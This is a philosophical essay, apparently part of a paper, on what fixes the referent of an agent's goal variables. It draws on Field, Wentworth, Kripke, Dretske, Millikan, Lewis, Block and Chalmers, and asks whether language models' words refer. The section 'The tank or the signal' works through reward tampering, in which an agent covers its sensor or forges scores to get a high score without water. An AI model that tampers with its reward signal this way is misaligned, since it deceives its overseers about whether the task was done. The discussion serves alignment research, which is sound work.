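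For an agent that acts, W is more than a shorthand for correlations. In the controller's model, a refill changes what is in the tank, which then affects the readings, while wiping the sensor affects only the readings. The agent needs this distinction to choose between the two actions, and the correlations among past readings don't include it. Everitt's complaint still applies to a latent variable that doesn't help an agent distinguish the effects of its actions.

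### The pointers problem

If an agent's utility depends on latent variables, we need to know what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in someone else's model. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* treats this as the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that does what people value. He represents a person as a Bayesian agent who infers things like trees, cars and other people's happiness from her senses. Her utility depends on these things themselves, so she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

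In his opening example, an AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if their pictures show mass graves, but she can't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI concludes that she prefers killings to stay out of the news. It has learned what raises her estimate of her utility, but we would like to say it has missed her actual utility.

This claim assumes that her actual utility is well defined outside her model. But suppose she values the happiness of ghosts. She doesn't merely want to believe that ghosts are happy, and there are no ghosts whose happiness could make her utility high or low. Wentworth calls talk of satisfying such values in the real world a "type error". An AI that used her model would predict badly, and an AI that used a better model might find nothing in it that her utility was about. Watching her choices wouldn't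 solve the problem, because they depend on her estimates, and we couldn't learn from them how much she cares about people they never affect.

A goal can have a complete role factor but no target. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives the example of Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain Kurt's psychology fully even if nothing is holy. De Font Reaulx treats whether anything makes Kurt's representations of value accurate as a further question.

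A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that we shouldn't impose a correspondence between models from outside. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person it is helping doesn't, she has good reason to distrust its plans even if it has her utility function exactly right. So the AI should learn both her utility function and the prior she would endorse on reflection. People already have ways of coping when something they value turns out not to exist, and the AI should follow the ones they approve of. This is a good answer for people, but for a controller it means consulting credences like P(W|M), which a small machine may not have.

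### When latent variables correspond

Wentworth says at least some latent variables seem to correspond to structures in the world. An alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell turn this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). They note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

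The theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses.

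She can be sure if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. A latent variable that meets both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural over two well-separated regions. We can estimate it accurately from either region, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region provides almost no information about the other.

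If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, then its value is information they share. Any information they share has to go through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know one of them. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

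Both conditions can hold approximately. We can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, and each part of the world leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

We can apply the theorem to the controller with a clarity sensor and a heat sensor, whose readings are independent given whether the tank holds water. A single reading from either sensor leaves about 0.60 bits of uncertainty about W on average, so the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves no more than 1.2 bits. This limit is uninformative because W has only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. If each sensor instead takes twenty readings with independent errors, and we treat each set of twenty as one part of the world, either set leaves less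 than 0.001 bits, and the limit falls below 0.002. Any model that gives the readings the same probabilities and explains the connection between the sensors must then contain a variable that almost determines W.

The result changes if we bring back the clear coolant, which has a credence of 0.1 and affects both sensors just as water does. However many readings the controller takes, its credence in W can't rise above about 0.83 (0.5/0.6), and on average about 0.39 bits of uncertainty about W remain. "The tank holds water or coolant" is now approximately natural over the two sets of readings, but W isn't. Bob could explain all the readings with a variable for that broader condition, without anything in his model that distinguishes water from coolant. If Alice's goal is water, the theorem doesn't guarantee that she can state it in Bob's terms.

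Even a natural latent variable is unique only up to relabelling. Alice might use temperature and Bob minus temperature, so that Bob makes the gas as cold as he can when he maximises his variable. This is easier to resolve than the rotation, because the agents can compare their variables across the same observations and see that one rises as the other falls. But they must already agree on which of Alice's observations match which of Bob's. The two controllers on Earth and Twin Earth also assign the same probabilities to their readings, and the translation pairs one W with the other although the liquids differ. Natural latents connect one model to another, but something else is needed to connect either model to H2O.

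### The tank or the signal

Something in the tank causes a reading, and someone may use the reading to produce a score. An agent's goal could be about the cause, the reading, or the score.

Suppose an agent learns what to aim at from a score of 1 or 0, which an engineer sends it every evening. It considers two hypotheses. On the contents hypothesis, it scores 1 when the tank holds water, and on the reading hypothesis, it scores 1 when the sensor reads clear. The sensor is new and hasn't misread once in 200 days, so both hypotheses gave every past score the same probability. By Bayes's rule, the odds after the data D are

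P(contents|D) / P(reading|D) = [P(D|contents) / P(D|reading)] × [P(contents) / P(reading)].

The first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds are still the prior odds. If the agent began with odds of 9 to 1 on the contents hypothesis, it has the same odds after 200 days and would still have them after 200,000 days.

The agent knows that the tank is empty. It can order a refill, which has a 0.95 chance of bringing water and lowers its score by 0.2. It can also clip a block of clear glass over the sensor, which makes the sensor read clear whatever is in the tank and lowers its score by 0.01. The table gives its expected score after these deductions.

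| Action | Contents hypothesis | Reading hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Refill | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cover the sensor | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Do both | 0.74 | 0.79 |

An agent with credence 0.9 in the contents hypothesis only refills the tank, while one with credence 0.1 only covers the sensor. Between about 0.21 and 0.8, the agent does both, using the glass as a low-effort safeguard in case the contents hypothesis is false. These agents might have behaved identically for 200 days, and only their priors explain why they now differ. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses such problems with causal influence diagrams, which represent how an agent's decisions affect what its utility depends on.

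Here the agent is uncertain about a matter of fact, and evidence can help. The engineer can cover the sensor herself on a day when the tank is empty and send the score she thinks appropriate. The contents hypothesis predicts 0 and the reading hypothesis predicts 1, so one test is enough to distinguish them.

The hypothesis that the score itself matters, whatever produces it, is harder to test. An agent that treats scores as reports about the tank can have exactly the same expectations about which scores will arrive as an agent that aims at the scores themselves. Every test the engineer runs ends in a score, so no series of scores will change the odds between these two views, even though the agents would act differently if they could forge a score.

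De Font Reaulx recommends that we treat a reward signal as information about what has basic value, rather than as the target itself. The original controller already treats its sensor this way. There is also some reason not to assume that agents aim at the last link, since Levine points out that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't end up seeking the reward itself, especially once their surroundings differ from those in training. But if the signal is only evidence, we still have to know what it is evidence of, and the data so far may fit several answers.

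Uncertainty of this kind differs from indeterminacy in the goal. Suppose the tank's contents and the sensor's reading always agreed during training, and the agent learned a single variable, Y, which it uses to predict both and to which it assigns a utility of 1. This agent isn't unsure whether Y concerns the tank or the sensor, because it has no sentences that state the alternatives, and so no credences about them that an experiment could change.

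If the glass block stops the sensor's reading from matching the state of the tank, the agent needs two variables in place of Y, and it has to assign its utility to one of them or divide it between them. Its program may already contain a rule for doing this, which we could discover beforehand. If it doesn't, the agent's goal favoured neither the tank nor the sensor, so the engineer can't settle the matter by running more tests and has to change the agent.

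### Newton's "mass"

An agent can also conflate two things in one variable because its theory is wrong. Field's 1973 paper *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* is about how scientific terms refer when a new theory replaces an old one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially refers to both relativistic mass and proper mass (also called rest mass) but doesn't determinately refer to either.

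In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass doesn't depend on its speed. According to special relativity, no quantity has both of these properties, but two quantities each fit part of the role that "mass" had for a Newtonian. Relativistic mass times velocity equals momentum, but relativistic mass grows with speed. Rest mass is the same at every speed, but rest mass times velocity is less than a moving body's momentum.

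Suppose an agent that accepts Newton's theory has the goal of maximizing the mass of a 1 kg body. It can accelerate the body to 0.6 of the speed of light, or leave it at rest and add 0.1 kg of material. Acceleration multiplies the body's relativistic mass by 1/√(1 − 0.6²), or 1.25.

| Action | Relativistic mass | Rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate the body | 1.25 kg | 1 kg |
| Add 0.1 kg at rest | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |

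Acceleration is the better action if the goal concerns relativistic mass, and the worse one if it concerns rest mass. The agent will add the material, because it expects acceleration to leave the mass at 1 kg. That expectation comes from the theory that is wrong, so it is not evidence that the goal concerns rest mass. If we accelerated the body anyway, the agent would get 1.25 kg by dividing momentum by velocity, or 1 kg by weighing the body on a balance travelling alongside. Whether the result surprised the agent would depend on which measurement it made, and neither result would establish what "mass" had referred to.

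The ambiguity makes no practical difference at everyday speeds. At 30 metres per second, the two masses of a 1 kg body differ by about five parts in 10¹⁵. Adding the material is the better choice under both candidates until the body's speed passes about 0.42 of the speed of light. So an agent could have a long record of success with a goal about "mass" and still have no determinate target when new actions become available later.

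Some questions about the goal still have answers under partial reference. We can count a sentence as true if it is true on both candidates, false if it is false on both, and neither otherwise. "The body's mass is at least 1.05 kg" is then true if the agent adds the material, and neither true nor false if it accelerates the body. If the agent does both, the body has a relativistic mass of 1.375 kg and a rest mass of 1.1 kg, which is at least as good on each candidate as either action alone.

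When it has to choose, the agent could average the candidates, as an uncertain agent would. If relativistic mass gets a weight of w, acceleration is worth 1 + 0.25w and adding the material is worth 1.1, so acceleration is the better choice if w is above 0.4. For the agent that didn't know what its score tracked, the weight was a credence, which evidence could in principle improve. But if "mass" partially refers to both quantities, there is no fact about which one is the real target, so w can't be a credence and whoever sets it is adding something to the goal.

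The fact that physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass doesn't show that Newton's word referred to it. Rest mass is a good candidate, since it belongs to the body itself and is the same for every observer. But a Newtonian relied just as heavily on the connection between mass and momentum, and later physicists could have kept the word for the quantity that preserves that connection. Their choice determines what *we* mean by "mass", but it gives an agent that still has Newton's theory no reason to prefer one action in the table to the other.

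## What could fix the target

The controller's credences and utilities don't determine which liquid W is about. Similar gaps arise with the two matching tanks, the tank and its sensor, and Newton's "mass". In each case, some fact beyond credences and utilities might determine what the symbol refers to. Philosophers have proposed several relations between a symbol and the world that could do this, but a relation that solves one of the four problems may not solve another.

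### Where a word comes from

On Kripke's causal theory, a name refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain of uses that led to the speaker's own. Kripke supported this with cases in which speakers are wrong about nearly everything they believe about the person named. Suppose the real Moses was a travelling Egyptian fig merchant who made up the stories about the bulrushes and the burning bush. Block agrees with Kripke that we would then say Moses didn't do the things in the Bible, not that there was never any Moses. So the chain seems to determine what the name refers to, rather than the descriptions we associate with it.

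The controller has a causal history too. H2O has produced nearly all of its clear readings, while XYZ has produced nearly all of its copy's. If causal history fixes reference, the two machines have different targets, and the original keeps its target when we move it to Twin Earth. Causal history also distinguishes the two matching tanks, because each of the agent's variables is wired to only one valve.

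But contact, like correlation, doesn't fix a single target. The sensor's contact with H2O has also been contact with a clear liquid and with a liquid from the mains, and the controller has nothing like the intention that Putnam relies on to choose among them. The controller's history also includes every link between the tank and a score, so that history doesn't single out one of them. History doesn't help with "mass" either, because every body that Newtonians weighed had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass.

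Other people's use of a word can do more to fix what it refers to than the speaker's own contact with things. Tyler Burge's best-known example is a man who believes his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, so his belief is false. If he had lived the same life among people who also used the word for pains in the thigh, the belief he expressed with those words might have been true. Block would either include the experts in the causal chain or add a third, social factor. Chalmers suggests that such a speaker is disposed to infer "x has the disease called 'arthritis' in this community" from "x has arthritis".

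Deference could even give a Newtonian agent a determinate goal. Suppose the agent learns the word "mass" from present-day physicists and uses it for whatever they call mass. Its goal then concerns rest mass, although its own theory doesn't distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. Deference can't help the original controller, because nobody else uses its symbol W and nothing in its program adjusts W to anyone's usage.

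### Whether a language model's words refer

Deference matters most for language models, since they get all their words from people. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that these models may capture much of what words mean through the relations among their internal states, a view close to conceptual role theory. On this view, a model's words aren't shown to be meaningless by their lack of a direct connection to things in the world, since people also understand many words that don't refer to any object.

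Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the models may have reference as well. A model's training text is more than a pattern of marks, because people wrote most of it to talk about things. Someone who overhears the name "Peano" can use it to refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing true about him. A model might borrow reference from its training text in a similar way.

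Kripke thought that a borrower also has to intend to use the name as the lender did. If I like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to a pet aardvark, I have borrowed the word but not its reference. It isn't clear what would count as this intention in a language model, but we can at least test for the disposition that Chalmers describes. We could tell a model that doctors apply "arthritis" only to joints, and see whether it stops using the word for a pain in the thigh. A model that does so treats the experts' usage as a standard for its own.

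Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a more general approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think externalist theories of reference contain features that fit only human speakers, and that we should remove those features before applying the theories to AI systems. This seems sensible, since we have no reason to expect a machine to borrow words exactly as a person does. But the result depends on which features we remove. If a history of human use were enough for reference, without any counterpart of the borrower's intention, a photocopier's output would refer too.

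In one sense the photocopier's output does refer. Block says that representations someone has to read, such as the words on a page, have "inherited" meaning, while those in a thinker's head need no reader and have "autonomous" meaning. A model's printed sentence "the tank holds water" can be about water just as a page is, because its readers take it that way. This isn't enough to give the model a goal. Suppose a language model runs the tank and prints that sentence, while the internal state that controls when it orders a refill follows the clarity sensor. The word "water" may well refer to H2O, but we would still have to ask what the internal state is about. The reference of the words matters more if the model writes down its goal, reads it back, and uses it to choose its actions.

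### The information a state carries

A thermometer indicates the temperature, and the rings in a stump indicate the age of the tree. Fred Dretske hoped to explain representation by relations like these. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it.

Suppose the controller's probabilities match how often things really happen. By Dretske's standard, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, it is certain. After a clear reading, the probability that the tank holds water is only 0.82, so the reading doesn't carry the information that the tank holds water. Neither does the controller's credence of 0.82 in W, but it does carry the information that the sensor read clear, since the credence has that value only after a clear reading.

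Relaxing the standard doesn't help much. After one reading, the credence in W carries 0.99 bits of information about the reading and only 0.40 bits about the tank's contents. Changing the numbers can't reverse this order, because a state that responds to the tank only through a reading can never carry more information about the tank than about the reading.

Adding more sensors helps. With thirty clarity sensors that err independently, the credence in W carries almost a full bit of information about the contents, compared with about 0.42 bits about any one reading. But it carries still more about how many sensors read clear, because that number determines the credence exactly. We would need a reason other than the amount of information to prefer the contents to this number.

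The small transformers in the hidden Markov experiments raise the same question. Their activations carry information about the hidden state of the process that produced the text, but all of that information comes from the text. An account based on information alone therefore gives no reason to say that a network represents the hidden state rather than a complicated fact about the preceding symbols.

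Mistakes are also hard to explain if information fixes the target. Suppose clear coolant sometimes gets into the tank and raises the credence in W as water does. If W refers to whatever regularly has this effect, it refers to anything that is either water or coolant, and the controller makes no mistake about the coolant. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Altschul (2015) regards it as a serious shortcoming of both causal and teleological theories of perceptual content. Dretske proposed counting only what happens while the agent is learning. But if coolant would have raised the credence during that period too, W seems to exclude coolant only because none happened to get into the tank then.

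This approach separates the matching tanks, provided that each variable responds mainly to its own tank. It also connects W with H2O on Earth and with XYZ on Twin Earth. But if we move a controller from Earth to Twin Earth, this approach, unlike a causal history, may change the controller's target, because W soon carries information about XYZ. And at everyday speeds, any state that tracks one of the two masses tracks the other just as well.

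### What training selected for

Ruth Millikan and others explain representation in terms of biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a noise, because hearts have lasted because they pump. In the crude version that Chalmers gives, a mental symbol refers to cats if cats produce it when the system is doing what evolution selected it to do. This allows for error, because a symbol can also occur when the system isn't working as it should. If a small dog at dusk produces the symbol for cats, the symbol still refers only to cats.

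Training can take the place of evolution. Suppose two agents each learn a single variable Y over 200 days, during which the sensor never misreads. The first agent's engineer tests the liquid with a chemical probe every evening and bases the score on the result. The second agent's engineer bases the score on the sensor's reading. Both agents receive the same scores and end up with the same program, but the first agent's scores depended on whether the tank held water, and the second's on whether the sensor read clear. If function fixes reference, this difference in training makes Y about water in the first agent and about the reading in the second, even though the agents don't differ internally.

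Training adjusts the program according to the score, and water affected the first agent's program only by raising its score, so we might still say that training selected Y for tracking high scores rather than water. Biology has a similar problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favoured this habit because such things were usually food in the frog's surroundings. Millikan looks at what must be present for the frog's other systems to do their work, which suggests that the frog's state is about food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to, which suggests small, dark, moving things. For the first agent, Millikan's approach favours water, while Neander's may favour clarity, since the sensor responds to clarity. So appealing to function may not settle what Y is about.

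Function can also separate H2O from XYZ, but only if the difference affected training. If any clear liquid would have passed the evening test, nothing in the training favours H2O. Likewise, an agent trained only with slow bodies would have done equally well by tracking either kind of mass. Function separates the two matching tanks more easily, because only filling the left one earned the score.

If functions depend on history, an agent without a history also has no functions. Suppose someone builds a perfect copy of the first agent this morning from a printout. The copy will keep its tank full as reliably as the original, but on Millikan's view its states don't yet have any function, so its goal has no target. For machines, we could appeal to the purpose of whoever built the copy, but we would then be explaining the machine's target by what a person had in mind. And if nobody understands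 the agent's program, the person who builds the copy may have no particular liquid in mind.

### Best fit and natural kinds

Another approach is to interpret all of an agent's symbols together, choosing the references that make its beliefs and actions most reasonable given its situation. David Lewis developed a theory of this kind and added that some things are better candidates for reference than others. If "H2O" and "H2O until next Tuesday, and coolant afterwards" fit an agent's use of a word equally well, Lewis would assign H2O, because only H2O is a natural kind.

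We need some such preference because of an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that a claim about structure alone has almost no content. Suppose we say only that there are four things which some relation arranges in a row. Any four things will do, such as a tank, a lamp, a valve and a spoon, because we can list them in that order and let the relation hold between each one and the next. So we have claimed only that there are at least four things.

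The same objection applies to Field's roles. We can number a hundred days from 1 to 100 and interpret W as true on days 1 to 50, and C as true on days 1 to 45 and 51 to 60. W and C are both true on 45 days, W alone on 5, C alone on 10, and neither on 40. These frequencies match all the controller's credences in W and C, including the conditional ones. Yet on this interpretation W is only about the day's number and has nothing to do with liquids.

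Lewis's preference excludes that interpretation, because the contents of a tank are a far more natural subject than an arbitrary list of days. It also favours H2O over "clear liquid from the mains". H2O and XYZ are equally natural, so it doesn't settle which of them is the referent unless we add that the referent must be in the agent's surroundings. It can't distinguish between two matching tanks at all. It may determine a referent for "mass" where the other theories don't, since rest mass is the same for every observer and might therefore count as more natural. But that result would come entirely from the ranking of candidates, not from the agent's use of the word.

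Trained systems are a reason to apply the preference for natural kinds with care. A network that sorts photographs of dogs might respond to a mixture of fur texture and background that no scientist would call a natural kind. If we assign it the nearest natural kind, we may conclude that it is detecting dogs and making odd mistakes, when it is accurately detecting the mixture. We would then make poor predictions about how it sorts new types of photographs.

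Chalmers limits the choice of interpretations differently, by giving perceptual representations their content first. He thinks causal and teleological theories are promising for perception but seem hopeless for concepts such as democracy. He therefore proposes two tiers, in which most concepts get their content from their inferential connections to a small basic group. He points to several recent books with this structure, including one by Robbie Williams that builds a best-fit theory on top of Neander's account of perception.

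This arrangement blocks the reinterpretation above. If C already refers to the sensor's actual readings, we can't reassign it to a convenient list of days. But the basic group has to include more than readings. If the sensor read clear on 55 of the hundred days, W has to be true on 45 of those days and on 5 of the other 45 to match the controller's credences. More than 10¹⁶ sets of days meet this condition, and most of them have nothing to do with water.

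The rest of the controller's model removes the surplus. In that model, the state that W describes affects the reading, and a refill changes that state, whereas an arbitrary set of days doesn't affect anything. But this works only if "affects" has a fixed meaning of its own, since otherwise we could reinterpret it too. Chalmers includes concepts of law and cause in the basic group, but he is unsure how they get their content. He suggests either a kind of direct acquaintance or a distinctive role in inference. He also doubts that we can explain the content of perceptual concepts without bringing in conscious experience. For a machine, we would have to rely on causal or teleological accounts at the lower level, and these still have their problems about tanks and signals.

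### Roles that extend outside the agent

Harman's one-factor theory lets roles extend to the objects that an agent perceives and acts on. Block tests this with an astronaut from Earth who splashes down in a sea of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, even though the astronaut's word "water" is now connected with XYZ in perception and action. He argues that a word's role depends on its normal context, which for the astronaut is Earth.

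Harman makes a similar addition for words that a speaker only half understands. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still use "elm" to refer to elms, so Harman includes in that speaker's role for "elm" the part the word plays in the minds of experts. Block raises the case of a person who refers to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation she mostly misunderstood. Her role for "Aristotle" would apparently have to stretch back through every earlier speaker to Aristotle himself, at which point the outer part of the role looks just like a causal theory of reference.

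In 1986 Block concluded that the two theories might differ only in words. He later withdrew this conclusion for theories that include *all* of a person's inferences in a role. He explains that his account of the person who changed her mind about toads and warts needs a reference factor that stays the same between her assertion and her denial. If there is only one factor and it includes every inference, nothing stays the same. This gives us a reason to keep the factors separate, because we want to be able to say that the controller still has its old target after a reading has changed its credences.

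The computer scientist William Rapaport, by contrast, holds that the internal factor is enough for understanding. An agent that perceives things has internal symbols for them as well as for words, so the relation between a word and a thing becomes a relation between two symbols inside the agent. Block's account of learning physics gives this some support. He learned how "force", "mass" and "energy" relate to one another and to some old terms, and how to get the right numbers in answers, without ever learning definitions of them in terms he already knew.

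Jerry Fodor mocked an earlier theory of this sort by supposing that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is an instruction to check whether a certain sentence appears in a certain library book. The question then doesn't seem to be about Napoleon. Block replies that an internal role doesn't have to determine what a question is about, because the reference factor does that. Someone who has only the internal factor can't give this reply. Rapaport may be right that the internal factor is enough for understanding, in one good sense of the word. But the owner of a tank wants water in it, and an agent's internal link between a symbol for "water" and a symbol for the tank's contents would be the same on Twin Earth.

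### What holds the two factors together

If we keep both factors, we have to explain how they fit together. Fodor and Lepore point out that the plausible theories of how symbols connect with the world apply to one symbol at a time. If "dog" means *dog* because dogs cause people to use it, a language could contain that word and no others. But a word's role depends on many other words. This raises the question of whether a word's role and its connection with the world could be completely unrelated. As Block reports, Fodor and Lepore ask why there couldn't be a sentence with the role of "Water is wet" that is true if and only if 4 is a prime number. We would accept such a sentence without hesitation, even though it would be false because 4 is not prime.

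Block first responds that everyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, including the people who raised it. He doesn't know whether such a sentence is possible, but suspects that Burge's examples could be used to argue that it is. We might imagine a woman who joins a community without realising that it uses "Water is wet" as a code for a claim about the number 4. If she says the sentence and intends to mean whatever the community means, perhaps she has made that claim. But this doesn't explain why such cases don't happen all the time.

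A related objection concerns mistakes. Suppose the controller has a high credence in W when its tank is full of coolant. If the reference factor determines what W is about, then W is about H2O and the controller is wrong. If the role determines it, then W applies to anything the controller treats in this way, and the controller is right. A two-factor theorist wants to say that the controller is wrong, but to do so without assuming her conclusion, she needs a reason to give reference priority.

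Block's earlier paper contains a better answer to both objections. He holds that a word's role determines what *kind* of relation fixes its reference, and the surroundings determine what stands in that relation. The clearest case is "I", which you and I use in the same way, though it refers to you when you speak and to me when I do. Our use of "Moses" makes a causal theory true of that name. If we had reacted to the story of the fig merchant by saying there was no Moses, a theory based on descriptions would have been true of it instead. "Water" refers to H2O here, XYZ on Twin Earth and another liquid on a third planet. It doesn't refer to the number 4 on any of them, because a number isn't a liquid anyone could have come across.

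On this account the factors don't compete. Applying W to the coolant is a mistake by the agent's own standard if the agent uses W for the same liquid that has usually been in its tank, but not if it uses W for any clear liquid. But an agent's use of a symbol may not settle which of these rules it follows. In that case the objection about priority stands, because whoever says that the controller is mistaken has chosen the rule for it.

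### Whether Field's roles are rich enough

Block's answer requires the role to contain something like a rule, and other philosophers have tried to say what the rule is. Brian Loar proposed that a thought has a second set of conditions besides its ordinary truth conditions. Roughly, a possible world meets these conditions if the thought would be true when someone had it there. Oscar and his counterpart can both have the thought they express as "water is wet", and the same possible worlds meet these conditions for both.

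Chalmers gives a more exact account, which uses complete descriptions of ways the world might be, written only in basic vocabulary. A sentence S holds at such a description D if an ideal reasoner who understood S could work out "if D, then S" without further evidence. The word "water" picks out H2O given a description of Earth, and XYZ given a description of Twin Earth. In each case this is roughly the main clear, drinkable liquid. Chalmers calls this pattern a primary intension. It is narrow, because Oscar and his counterpart share it. Together with the facts about each planet, it may determine what each man's word refers to.

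Field's conditional credences look well suited to this. We can replace Chalmers's reasoner with the agent itself, and say that S holds at D for an agent if P(S|D) is 1 or very close to it. We can also state Block's point about Moses in terms of credences. Given that the stories about Moses are false and trace back to a fig merchant of that name, someone with a high credence that Moses existed uses the name as Kripke describes, while someone with a low credence uses it as short for a description.

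The supposition has to be detailed enough to rule out other explanations of the controller's credence. The rebuilt controller had a credence of 0.9 in W supposing that the mains deliver XYZ, but this doesn't show that it counts XYZ as water, since it might expect someone to have filled the tank from another source. If we also suppose that the tank is full of XYZ and nothing else, that explanation is ruled out. A credence near 1 in W then means that the controller applies W to XYZ, and a credence near 0 means that it doesn't. Many of these suppositions will have a credence of zero, so we need Popper functions to condition on them.

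Chalmers would still object to using every credence. He wants only the inferences that belong to a concept, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one to "untidy". His main worry about his own theory is how to identify the right inferences without already knowing what the concept means. Field's roles make no such distinction. But complete descriptions make this less serious, because an opinion about bachelors has little effect once we suppose exactly how tidy each of them is, which leaves the agent's judgement about whether the word applies.

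The more serious limitation is that D consists of sentences too. When we reinterpreted W as a claim about the number of the day, we also reinterpreted C, and every conditional credence stayed the same. We can reinterpret a description of Twin Earth in the same way. So Field's roles can show how the reference of "water" depends on what other words refer to, but, as with Russell's descriptions, some words need a different connection to the world. Chalmers's lower tier is meant to supply it. Field can use Block's reply if he adds this connection, but otherwise he has no answer to the question about the number 4.

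He can use the reply only for an agent with a wide enough range of credences. People, and perhaps large language models, have credences about fig merchants, experts and strange liquids, and these help determine which theory of reference applies to their words. The original controller has credences only about the contents of one tank and the reading of one sensor. It has no sentences about XYZ, the history of W or anyone else's use of W, so W's role is compatible with every theory in this section. We could decide that the controller's target is H2O because the tank has always held H2O, or clear liquid because its only sensor measures clarity, but either choice relies on a theory of reference that the controller's own use of W doesn't support over the others.
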